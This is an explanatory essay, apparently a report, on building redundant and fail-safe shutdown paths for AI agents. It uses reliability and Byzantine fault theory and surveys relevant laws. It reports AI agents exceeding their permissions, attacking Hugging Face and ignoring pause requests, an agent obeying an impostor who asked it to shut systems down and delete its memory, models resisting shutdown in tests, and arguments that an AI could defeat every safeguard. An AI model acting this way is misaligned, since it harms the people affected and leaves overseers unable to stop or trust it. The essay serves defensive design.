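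Using AI monitors from different model families is a reasonable starting point, but the company should measure how independent they are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring the correlation between monitors again whenever a model is updated. The joint miss rate is a better guide than correlation because it also reflects accuracy. To measure it, a company can plant known problems in an agent's records and count how many get past both monitors.

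Measuring how often two AI monitors miss the same problem is much easier than measuring how often two pieces of equipment fail together. A computer can test both monitors on 1,000 planted problems in an afternoon. If both miss the same 42, the true rate of shared misses for problems of that kind is probably between 3% and 6%. The main weakness is that staff can plant only the kinds of problem they have thought of.

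Gorbett and colleagues offer a check for shared mistakes that does not require known answers. A company can ask each monitor about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "this payment was authorised" and "this payment was not authorised". If both monitors accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The check misses cases where both monitors consistently give the wrong answer.

Each person needs authority to act alone, or the second person adds another way for the stop to fail. They also need to know when it is their turn. If an alert goes to both engineers at once, each may assume the other is handling it. The insurer could alert one engineer first and, if ten minutes pass without a decision, alert the other and tell them that nobody has acted. A rule to pause in doubtful cases, like the one OpenAI adopted after the breach, also helps because doing nothing is no longer the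 easy choice.

Drills can test whether this works. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks, but Bunn notes that the guards know when a test is taking place. People are less likely to leave the work to others when they know that someone is watching, so an unannounced drill would be more realistic. It should include cases in which the evidence is ambiguous and the first responder has secretly agreed to do nothing.

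Each person still needs a separate node in the graph, but any data feed, manager or written instructions they share belong on the list of shared causes. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions and data should count as one judge, even if they run on different machines. Two different models can count as two for surviving an outage, but any estimate of how often they miss a problem should use the measured rate at which both miss it.

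## What if a component sends false messages, or the AI system works against the stop?

The people and monitors on a shutdown path can misjudge a problem, but so far we have assumed that the equipment between them and the agents either works or goes silent. A faulty console might instead report that the agents have halted while they are still running. Engineers call it a Byzantine failure when a component keeps working but sends false or inconsistent messages. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors.

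Silent failure is easier to handle because any message that still arrives is genuine. After a Byzantine failure, in which a component may send false messages, the receiver also has to decide which messages to believe. This can happen without an attacker, as when a web page shows an hour-old status.

### Why it takes three paths to outvote one

If an operator sends a stop order along several node-disjoint paths and up to f components between the endpoints fail, the failures affect at most f paths, because each component lies on at most one path. Menger's theorem makes it reasonable to consider only the paths, and *Optimal Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* uses it to treat a network as a bundle of separate wires.

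If failed components only fall silent, f+1 paths are enough, because at least one copy arrives and the stop point can act on it. With only f paths, every copy might be lost.

Suppose that failed components can also forge an order. The stop point must not act on f forged copies, so it should act only when it receives f+1 matching ones. It must also act on a real order when f paths block it, so f+1 genuine copies must still arrive. This requires f + (f+1) = 2f+1 paths.

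With only 2f paths, no rule for reading the copies can both obey every real stop order and reject every forged one. The paths can be split into two groups, A and B, of f paths each. In one case, the operator orders a stop and failed components block the copies on B. In another, the operator orders nothing and failed components forge the order on A. The stop point receives the same messages in both cases, so any rule that stops the agent in the first also stops it in the second.

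| What up to f components may do | Disjoint paths needed | The stop point acts on | Paths when f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall silent | f+1 | any copy | 2 |
| Fall silent or forge orders | 2f+1 | f+1 matching copies | 3 |
| The same, but orders carry reliable signatures | f+1 | any copy with a valid signature | 2 |

A company with two paths and no signatures has to risk either forged stops or blocked ones. If the stop point waits for two copies, one silent component prevents every stop. If it acts on a single copy, one false component can halt the agent without an order, but no single component on the paths can prevent a stop. So two paths can still satisfy the design rule when a component sends false messages, as long as the stop point acts on a single copy. The third path protects only against forged stops.

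This reasoning assumes that the paths carry only stop orders. If they also carry an order to resume, a forged copy could undo a real stop, so it would be sensible to require matching copies on both paths before restarting the agents. Similarly, when two status reports disagree about whether the agents have halted, the operator should assume they are still running.

### The conditions behind the counts

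Dolev (1981) proved in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* that 2f+1 copies are enough when the sender and receiver are reliable. The receiver must know in advance which routes the copies will take. Every component must be able to identify the neighbour that sent it a message, and a reliable component adds that neighbour's name before passing the message on. A false component can invent part of a route, but the next reliable component still records which neighbour sent it the message. The receiver discards any copy whose recorded route differs from the planned one.

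Many ordinary arrangements would not meet these conditions. If three alerts reach an engineer by email, anyone who can write to that inbox can produce all three. A technician who receives three telephone calls can't tell from the voices whether the calls came over separate lines.

Someone must also choose f in advance, and the guarantee ends if more than f components fail. Dolev explains why the proof needs this limit. If a component receives one version of a message and all the others report receiving a different one, this doesn't prove that the sender is faulty, because that component and the sender might be the only two reliable ones in the network.

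The requirement for a reliable sender causes the most trouble with warnings, because the AI system itself may send them. If agents write their own logs, three disjoint paths will deliver three matching copies of a false log. Voting protects a message in transit but cannot show that it was true when sent. The overseers need separate observations to check that, such as the bank's record of the insurer's payments.

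A faulty sender may also tell different receivers different things. In *The Byzantine generals strike again*, Dolev (1982) proves that all the reliable components can still reach the same decision if and only if the number of faulty components is less than one-third of the total and less than half of the network's connectivity. Tolerating one faulty component therefore requires at least four components and a connectivity of at least three.

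A two-connected network fails this test, as a ring of four components shows. Let x and y be two components that can reach each other only through u or w. If u is faulty, it can alter the messages it passes on so that x and y always receive different versions of a message. Even given that either u or w is faulty, x and y can't determine which.

Agreement of this kind matters for a shutdown only when several stop points have to act together. The insurer's reserve system, for example, starts when the main racks stop responding. A faulty console could send the main racks a stop order and the reserve an order to carry on, and the agents would resume work at the second site. If each site can safely act on a genuine order by itself, the insurer only needs to deliver that order reliably to each site.

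Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork, Orli Waarts and Moti Yung added secrecy in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (1993). The message had to arrive without error, and the components under an opponent's control had to learn nothing about it. Secrecy could matter if a company did not want a compromised component to reveal a stop order before it took effect. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* (Desmedt and Wang, 2018) states the 1993 result: perfect secrecy and reliability require 2f+1 disjoint paths if all are two-way, and 3f+1 if all run one way from sender to receiver.

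The larger number comes from hiding the message, which the sender does by splitting it into n pieces, one for each path. Any f pieces reveal nothing, and any f+1 are enough to recover the message. The best codes for this can correct up to (n − f − 1)/2 false pieces. Correcting f false pieces therefore takes at least 3f+1 paths, or four when f is one. A one-way stop order that doesn't have to be secret still takes only three.

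Desmedt and Wang also describe a mixture that would suit a shutdown path, which needs a return channel anyway to confirm that the stop worked. If a very small chance of error is acceptable, two paths to the receiver and one path back are enough to overcome one false component, provided that all three are disjoint:

1. The sender splits the message into two parts and sends one along each outgoing path, with a check code that the receiver can verify only by using a key from the other path.
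2. If both codes are correct, the receiver joins the parts and has the message.
3. If a code is wrong, the false component must be on an outgoing path, so the return path is sound. The receiver uses it to send back everything that arrived, along with a fresh key.
4. The sender sees which path altered the message and sends it again along the other, with a code made from the fresh key.

The sender always has a message to send in this scheme, so if it were used for shutdown, the operator's equipment would have to send "carry on" at regular intervals whenever nobody wanted a stop.

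### What signatures replace

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If nobody can forge the signature on a stop order, a false component can only block or spoil a copy, which has the same effect as silence. The company then needs only f+1 paths again, and the stop point can act on any copy with a valid signature. Lamport and colleagues found a similar difference for their generals. With spoken messages, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, but with unforgeable written messages, they can cope with any number of traitors.

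A signed order from last month's drill still has a valid signature, so each order needs a number or a date, and the stop point must refuse repeats. Shared keys can also cause the same problem as the shared sign-in service. If both engineers use one key from one vault, a fault in the vault disables both paths, and a thief who copies the key can forge orders on both. Separate keys don't help much if both stop points download their list of valid keys from the same server.

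Signatures also work only if forging them is too hard to compute, whereas the path counts hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A company that relies on signatures needs one fewer path but adds a key system, which belongs on its list of shared causes of failure.

The insurer's code word on paper works a little like a signature, because the technician can check that the caller knows it. But anyone who overhears it can reuse it. A numbered list of code words, each valid for one call, would prevent that at almost no cost.

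### When an opponent chooses the failures

The earlier figure of one double failure in 10,000 attempts describes accidents. An attacker would try to disable both channels deliberately, so the figure is almost useless for predicting whether an attack will succeed. A value of β estimated from past breakdowns has the same limitation, and so does a long run of successful drills, if nobody was attacking the channels at the time.

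Connectivity is still the smallest number of components that an opponent must compromise to block every route. That number is at least two for a path that satisfies the design rule.

Counting components assumes they are all equally hard to compromise, which is rarely true. A designer can instead weight each component by the effort needed to compromise it, then use the flow method, with these weights as capacities, to find the cut that requires the least total effort. In the earlier example with two laptops, a sign-in service, two buttons and an emergency account, any of four pairs of components could block every command. Suppose an attacker needs 5 days to compromise each laptop, 20 for the sign-in service, 3 for the first button and 4 for the second.

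| Pair that blocks every command | Days of effort |
|---|---|
| Both laptops | 10 |
| Second laptop and sign-in service | 25 |
| Sign-in service and second button | 24 |
| Both buttons | 7 |

The attacker would choose the buttons, so spending more on the sign-in service would achieve nothing. Doubling the effort needed to compromise both buttons would raise the lowest total only to 10, because the laptops would then be the easiest target. Every dangerous pair adds to the risk from accidents, but the pair that is easiest to compromise matters most against a well-informed opponent.

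Adding the two efforts assumes that compromising one component does not help with the other. If both buttons run the same software, one flaw may compromise both, and the total may be closer to 4 days than 7. Much of the theory does not address this problem. Desmedt, Wang and Burmester write in *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions* that the 1993 model assumes an opponent who can take over only a limited number of nodes. Any such limit is hard to justify if many nodes share a flaw.

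The designer can deal with this by counting causes instead of components, as in the check for shared-risk groups. If one cause can silence everything that depends on it, a channel must remain after any single cause is removed. If that cause can also forge orders, a channel must remain after any two causes are removed, so that the forgeries can be outvoted. As with the two halves, A and B, the stop point can't distinguish one cause blocking some copies from another forging the rest if the two together cover every channel.

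The company with a web console, an emergency script and an office terminal passes the check on single causes but fails the check on pairs. It therefore can't safely decide by majority vote, even though it has three ways to stop the agent.

### Three processors with one program

The Triton malware showed how voting can fail when one attack can reach every voter. In 2017, attackers installed it on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut down a process when, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous, so they are part of a shutdown path. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result. This is the 2f+1 arrangement for one fault, and it works well when a single processor breaks, but an attacker who could replace the program could replace it in all three.

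The attack was discovered because the plant stopped. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated, controllers shut the process down after a check found a mismatch between the programs in their redundant processors. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused this by accident while preparing to do physical damage. The redundancy helped, but only because the attackers made a mistake.

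Three AI monitors that install updates from the same server share a weakness, even if their judgements differ. A switch that a technician turns by hand is a better addition than a fourth monitor, because no software update can change what the switch does.

### Could one system cause every failure?

AI models have resisted shutdown in some laboratory tests. Perez treats the possibility of resistance as the main thing that is new about stopping agents, since an escalator does not work against the person who presses its stop button.

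Colgan and colleagues take the idea further in their analysis of the escalation ladder. They list four ways in which the measures short of cutting the electricity could all fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, someone or something may have turned the system's credentials and monitoring against its operators, or people may not agree in time that anyone has lost control. They argue that all four could happen together, however unlikely that seems, because a capable AI system could bring them about by influencing people or interfering with equipment. They call four failures at once "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

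This is a good argument against multiplying probabilities. Suppose each of four safeguards fails one time in ten. If an AI system that could defeat one of them could always defeat the others too, all four would fail together one time in ten.

The argument is less convincing as a prediction, because a system that tries to cause a failure may not succeed. If it had a 50% chance of defeating each safeguard, and defeating one did not help with the next, it would defeat all four only about 6% of the time. Its chances depend largely on whether it can reach the safeguards. The argument also assumes a system that wants to prevent a stop, but two of the four failures, an unwilling developer and a slow decision, can easily happen without one.

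### Who saw and stopped the July 2026 attack

The closest real case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff decided that the alert on June 27 did not justify a stop. After another alert on July 5, they took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling the July 5 alert did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

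Hugging Face stopped the main intrusion, which took place from July 11 to July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the activity. The company removed the intruder from its systems and revoked the affected credentials. When it reported the attack publicly on July 16, it still did not know which model was behind it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI, a new internal alert on July 19 led to an investigation, and on July 20 the two companies found they had been looking at the same stolen credentials. Tracing the attack to its source took four days from the public disclosure and nine from the start of the intrusion.

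Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own servers but could not stop the agents, which were still active inside OpenAI's network until July 19. OpenAI could have halted them at any time but did not know that it needed to. As in the problem of the two overseers, the one that could see the threat was not the one that could act on it. A telephone line would not have solved this, because Hugging Face did not know whom to call.

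The incident supports only part of the argument by Colgan and colleagues. Several safeguards did fail at once, but the agents need not have arranged it. OpenAI (2026) described them as intent on solving the test, and they were not especially well coordinated, since some disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI responded slowly largely because different people had separate pieces of the evidence. Hugging Face's monitoring still worked after the agents had gained extensive access to its systems.

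A company can plan for such an opponent without predicting what it will do. OpenAI now advises assuming that models may attack the controls, so the check for shared causes can include the AI system as one of the causes. The designer marks every component that the system can change, instruct or supply with information, removes them all at once, and checks whether a complete loop from a warning to a stop remains.

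In the insurer's case, this could remove the logs, the orchestrator, the console and the cloud control interface. An engineer with a mobile phone could still reach a technician at the rack switches, but would have no reason to call if every warning came from the logs. Somebody at the bank who is watching the payments could complete the loop by telephoning the engineer. The result is reliable only if the list of what the agents can reach is complete, and OpenAI's own list turned out to be too short.

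## Do extra channels cause unwanted stops, and should silence mean stop?

Every channel that can stop an AI system can also cause an unwanted stop, which is a shutdown that nobody needed, caused by an error, a malfunction or a forgery. For example, once the insurer has a telephone line to the technicians at the racks, a hoax caller may persuade them to switch the racks off.

### Failed stops against unwanted ones

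Let p be the probability that a channel fails when needed, and q the probability that it triggers wrongly within a year. The table compares four arrangements of channels with independent faults, using p = 1% and q = 5% as example values.

| What triggers a stop | Chance that a needed stop fails | Chance of an unwanted stop | Failed stops per 10,000 emergencies | Years with an unwanted stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
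| The only channel | p | q | 100 | 5% |
| Either of two channels | about p² | about 2q | 1 | 9.8% |
| Both of two channels | about 2p | about q² | 199 | 0.25% |
| Any two of three channels | about 3p² | about 3q² | 3 | 0.7% |

The 3p² arises because a two-of-three vote fails if any two channels fail, and three channels form three pairs. Voting improves on a single channel in both respects, but it needs a third channel and something to count the votes. If one device counts them, it is a single point of failure.

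Only the squared figures assume that the channels fail independently. Two channels that each trigger wrongly in 5% of years can't cause unwanted stops in more than 10% of years, however their faults are related. But if both read the same faulty sensor, requiring them to agree prevents few unwanted stops.

The q² is also crude because it counts two wrong triggers that occur months apart. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives a better formula for industrial shutdown systems. When both channels must agree, the yearly rate of unwanted stops is about

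2(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

Here λ is each channel's yearly rate of wrong triggers, T is the repair time in years, and β is the fraction of wrong triggers that channels share, as in the beta-factor model. With λ = 0.05, three-day repairs and no shared faults, an unwanted stop occurs about once in 24,000 years. With β = 0.1, it occurs about once in 200 years. Two-of-three voting then gives nearly the same figure, because shared triggers cause most of the unwanted stops in both arrangements.

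A company needs a separate estimate of β for wrong triggers. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of a stuck valve, which can fail to close when needed but can't close too early. The paper also gives the general rule that if a stop requires triggers from any k of n channels, the system can still stop after n − k channels have failed to trigger, and it keeps running after k − 1 have triggered wrongly. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so tolerating one fault of each kind takes three channels, the same number needed to outvote one false component.

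The better arrangement depends on how much failed stops and unwanted stops cost. Suppose an emergency occurs once in ten years and a failed stop costs $100 million. With the figures in the table, failed stops cost an average of $1,000 a year if either of two channels can act, and about $3,000 with two-of-three voting. Letting either channel act is cheaper overall if an unwanted stop costs $10,000, but voting is cheaper if it costs more than about $22,000, before counting the price of the third channel.

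### What unwanted stops do

Some processes are dangerous to halt abruptly. A chemical plant holds hot or pressurised material, and Perez explains that cutting the power at the wrong moment can release it. Operators therefore follow a sequenced shutdown, which stops equipment in a planned order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before removing power.

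Restarting is also risky. Lundteigen and Rausand note that shutdown and start-up put extra stress on equipment, and that hazardous events are more likely during start-up. Something as harmless as sunlight can trigger a fire detector and cause a false alarm.

Other people may depend on the system that stops. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that ending an AI agent's work in a high-stakes setting could cause significant economic loss. The insurer's customers might wait longer for their claims, and a delay would be more urgent at a hospital that relied on an agent to schedule operations.

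Unwanted stops also weaken the shutdown path, because people disable alarms that are often false. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Suppose staff bypass each of two channels for a tenth of the year, at unrelated times. Each channel is then bypassed or faulty about 10.9% of the time, and both fail together in about 1.2% of emergencies. That is slightly worse than a single channel that nobody bypasses.

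Even without a bypass, people may explain an alarm away. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure during a leak of toxic methyl mercaptan that killed four workers. Perez quotes the official investigation, which found that staff attributed the pressure to a common, long-standing condensate problem.

Fear of misuse can have a similar effect. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it expected pranksters to press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The worry about pranks was reasonable, since one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018. British trains limit the damage by having the alarm apply the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where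 passengers can get out safely.

An automatic stop has already cut off a legitimate AI agent by mistake. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which a server offered a fake credential as bait and cut off any agent that used it. In one run, this stopped three attacking agents within a minute of their receiving the bait. In another, a legitimate agent lost its access because it used the fake credential, even though its instructions contained the correct one. Each agent had its own identity, so cutting one off did not affect the others. Narrow stops like these make mistakes less harmful, but they can't replace a full stop.

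### The agent that obeyed a stranger

An unwanted stop can also come from someone with no authority to order it. Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested an agent called Ash on the messaging platform Discord. When a researcher posing as an outsider asked for sensitive information, Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed the account's display name to "Chris", but Ash still refused in the same channel because the account's permanent user ID had not changed.

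The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. Ash accepted the display name as proof of ownership and complied with requests to shut the system down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and reassign administrative access.

The second channel added a way to issue orders but didn't carry over the information that had exposed the impostor. Every stop channel therefore needs its own reliable check on who is giving the order. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, though this works only on platforms with such IDs. A stop that acts on the program and requires a proper login doesn't rely on the model to identify who is giving the order.

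Orders from other agents need checking as well. In another test, an outsider edited a document of rules that Ash had agreed to follow, and Ash then tried to shut down other agents. Ash also could not reliably stop itself. During an argument, it announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied whenever somebody new addressed it.

### Running only with permission

So far, stopping the system has required a message to arrive. Under a fail-safe default, the system runs only while a permission signal keeps arriving, and it stops if the signal ends for any reason. The control rods at Salem worked this way, falling when the electric current was lost. Many process plants also move towards a safe state when they lose power or signal. Perez describes this as the dominant industry practice, although the standard does not require it.

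Railways applied the idea to people. Under an 1898 rule book, a driver whose train set off a small explosive charge on the rail had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal.

In the example of two stop buttons behind one sign-in service, losing the service left nobody able to stop the agent. If the agent instead needed a fresh permission from that service every minute, losing the service would stop it. Likewise, if an engineer has to renew the permission and fails to, for example by falling asleep, the agent stops.

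### The same graph read both ways

Imagine a signal that travels from a server, s, to the insurer's agents, t, through gates g₁ and g₂. Consider two layouts:

- parallel gates: s→g₁→t and s→g₂→t
- gates in series: s→g₁→g₂→t

Suppose first that the signal is a stop order. With parallel gates, the order still arrives if either gate breaks and blocks it, whereas with gates in series, one broken gate prevents the stop. Parallel gates are therefore better for delivering a stop order, as the design rule suggests.

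Now suppose that the signal is permission to run, and that each of two engineers can close one gate to withhold it. With parallel gates, one gate stuck closed doesn't interrupt the agents, but stopping them requires closing both. If g₁ sticks open, the agents keep running even when g₂ is closed. With gates in series, closing either gate stops the agents, even if the other is stuck open. In general, closing any set of gates that cuts every permission path stops the system, so adding paths helps keep the agents running but makes them harder to stop.

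Pipelines use the series layout. Ye describes two shutdown valves, one after the other on a single pipe. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the pair can tolerate one valve that won't close. But the flow also stops if either valve closes when it shouldn't.

Menger's theorem still gives the number of disjoint paths, but under a fail-safe default this is the minimum number of gates that must block the signal before the agents stop. The ability to stop depends instead on the fewest gates on any path, because permission gets through only if every gate on some path stays open. *Generalized Convexity Properties and Shape Based Approximation in Networks Reliability* (2021) calls the size of a network's smallest cut its width and the size of its shortest path its length.

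Extra gates can reduce both unwanted stops and failed stops. Suppose each gate fails independently of the others, blocking the signal by mistake with probability a and sticking open with probability b when someone tries to close it. The last two columns use 1% for both a and b.

| Layout for permission | Unwanted stop | Failed stop | Unwanted stop at 1% | Failed stop at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
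| One gate | a | b | 1% | 1% |
| Two in series | about 2a | b² | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two in parallel | a² | about 2b | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two parallel paths, each with two gates in series | about 4a² | about 2b² | 0.04% | 0.02% |

In the last layout, each engineer controls one gate on each path. A gate that blocks the signal by mistake doesn't interrupt the agents, and a gate that sticks open doesn't prevent a stop, because the other engineer can close both paths.

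Edward Moore and Claude Shannon studied such layouts for electrical relays. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) explains that they replaced one unreliable relay with a network of relays. A network of width w and length l needs at least w × l gates. If we group the gates by the fewest gates a signal must pass to reach them, every path must use a gate from each of the first l groups. Each of those groups is therefore a cut and contains at least w gates. Tolerating one fault of each kind thus takes four gates. Two-of-three voting tolerates the same faults with three channels, but it needs a device that can count votes.

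Companies can create parallel permissions without meaning to. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider a worker program with permission from two independent sources. Withdrawing one permission should end the work that depends on it, but the worker may continue under the other. They credit *VERA* (2026) with making it an explicit goal to preserve valid alternatives. That goal makes sense for ordinary changes of access, since one department should not accidentally disable another's agent. But in an emergency, somebody must be able to withdraw every permission, so the company needs a list of them.

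### Timers and expiring credentials

A watchdog timer is a simple way to make silence mean stop. It counts down and acts unless a signal resets it. Many watchdogs restart a frozen machine, but one meant for shutdown has to keep the system off until an authorised person restarts it.

The delay before the timer acts involves another trade-off. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) describes agents that send regular "heartbeat" messages to a server. The server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay.

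Suppose the insurer sends its agents a permission heartbeat every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost. Stopping at the first loss would cause more than 31,000 unwanted stops a year. Waiting for two losses in a row would reduce this to about 310, and waiting for three would reduce it to about three. Each additional loss allowed before stopping also lets the agents run for another ten seconds after somebody withdraws permission. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so longer waits would probably prevent fewer unwanted stops than calculated here.

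Sending each heartbeat over two independent routes would reduce unwanted stops without a longer wait. But if old or forged heartbeats kept arriving on either route, the agents would keep running.

Whether silence should mean "stop" also depends on the direction of the signal. An agent can reasonably treat silence from its overseers as an instruction to stop. In *ASP*, however, heartbeats travel from the agent to the server, so if they cease, people know only that they have lost contact. The agent may still be working.

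Expiring credentials apply the same idea to access. An agent whose payment key lasts 15 minutes can no longer make payments 15 minutes after the last renewal, even if nobody can reach it. Time limits on the agents themselves likewise stop sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator.

Choosing how long permissions should last is difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent renewal requests tire people, who may respond by granting broad, lasting approval. Infrequent renewal leaves agents with permissions they no longer need. Automatic renewal avoids the fatigue, but a program that renews permissions without checking anything will keep a dangerous agent running indefinitely.

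Pending actions can also take effect after expiry. In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent queues a message and reserves something with an outside provider. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end, but a remote worker can still read the message and complete the reservation. They recommend a block at each place where an action takes effect, and they treat missing evidence as "indeterminate", never as a successful stop. In their tests, cancelling a task did not prevent an action already scheduled, but withdrawing the original authority and blocking the action at its destination together did.

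Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found similar gaps in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported a timeout. In five frameworks, one action could go ahead while another in the same step was waiting for approval. Khan built an external gate that holds each action until it has permission. The gate blocked every violation in tests on all six frameworks. In a set of simulated customer-service tasks, it refused no legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. These results hold only if every action passes through the gate, with no forgotten route around it.

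### Forgery, backup power and the lack of a safe state

Forgery is more dangerous when a system needs permission to keep running. A forged stop order interrupts service, but forged permission can keep a dangerous system running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies this risk for AI chips that would need a renewed licence after a set amount of computation.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip. Each block would check for a current licence and prevent essential operations without one. Digital signatures would guard against forged licences, and changing random numbers would guard against reused ones. The blocks form a series layout, so defeating one would not be enough to run the chip without a licence. However, faulty blocks could cause unwanted stops. If a chip had 1,000 blocks and each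 had a one-in-a-million chance of blocking wrongly, the chip would stop wrongly about once in 1,000 cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) regards enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

Backup power raises a related objection because it can keep machines running after a grid cut. The solution is to separate permission to run from the electricity supply and check that permission close to the agents. Backup power then keeps the checking device working, and the device still halts the agents when permission ends. Stored copies of a permission need the same attention as stored energy, because a server may keep using an old approval after the source stops sending new ones.

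The lack of a safe state is a harder problem, because shutting a system down can then cause harm. In July 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

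An AI agent can leave a task in a similarly unsafe state. If the insurer's agents stop after telling a customer that a payment is on its way but before sending it, somebody has to find the unfinished case. The usual solution is a sequenced stop with a time limit. The agents could stop accepting new claims, finish or reverse payments in progress, and then lose all access after two minutes, whether or not they had finished. They must not be able to extend the deadline by reporting that they need more time. If continuing is clearly more dangerous than stopping, the company should skip the sequence and cut off access immediately.

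Some systems can reduce their activity instead of halting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could run at reduced capacity after their licences expire. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) presents a method that narrows an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority lapses and restores it when the evidence returns. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading. Reduced activity is a reasonable response to a weak signal, but an agent that is already causing harm may still do a lot of damage with the access it has left.

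### Ordinary outages and the choice of default

The most practical objection is that networks fail much more often than AI emergencies occur, and an automatic response to lost contact can make an outage worse, as it did at Facebook. If the insurer's permission signal travelled over its office internet connection, every interruption would stop claims processing. A longer time limit and a second permission route would reduce the problem, but with the drawbacks already described.

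A fail-safe default therefore fits systems that can halt quickly and safely, especially if people may be unable to reach them later. Tests of an AI system's hacking ability are a good example, because interrupting a test does little harm compared with what an escaped agent could do. The default also suits temporary sub-agents and access to large payments.

Explicit stop commands over separate channels are a better fit than treating silence as a stop when an abrupt halt could injure people or remove a service they urgently need. Letting either channel trigger a stop is usually right if an unwanted stop has minor consequences. Two-of-three voting is worth the extra equipment when unwanted stops and missed stops both have serious consequences and the three channels really are different. Requiring two channels to agree makes sense mainly for permission to restart and for actions that are hard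 to reverse, such as destroying the only copy of a system's records.

One system can use more than one default. The insurer could let its agents keep reading documents during a short loss of contact, but have their payment access expire after ten minutes and block all their traffic after an hour. Either engineer could still order an immediate full stop by console or telephone, but a restart would need approval from both.

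## Do laws, standards or company rules require a second way to stop?

No AI rule now in force appears to require a second, independent way to stop a system, and most don't require any way to stop one. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven. Lawmakers could have drawn on rules from other fields, since American 911 rules call for separate circuits and nuclear regulators apply the single-failure criterion.

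Perez counted a provision if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires a built-in way to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Only the EU law, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others stop a service or one customer's use of it. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to cut off one customer while the system keeps running for everyone else. The provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

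### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to enable human overseers to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. One button satisfies this text, even if overseers reach it through the same sign-in service as everything else.

Under Article 15, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so a provider can comply without any redundancy. The article also concerns the AI system's own reliability. A reserve copy that starts automatically when the main one stops would count as redundancy in this sense, but it would make the system harder to stop.

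The Act gives four parties some power to halt a high-risk system: the human overseer, the deployer (the organisation using the system), the provider and a national authority. Some of these routes overlap, because the overseer works for the deployer and presses a button that the provider designed. The authority has no power over the button, but it can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, with a deadline of up to 15 working days, and can act itself if the operator doesn't. Perez adds that the Act tells these parties whom to notify but doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

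The start date for these duties is unsettled and needs checking. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request one to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown mechanism, so a company could receive a request it has no way to carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how emergency shutdown might work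 but adds no power to stop a running system.

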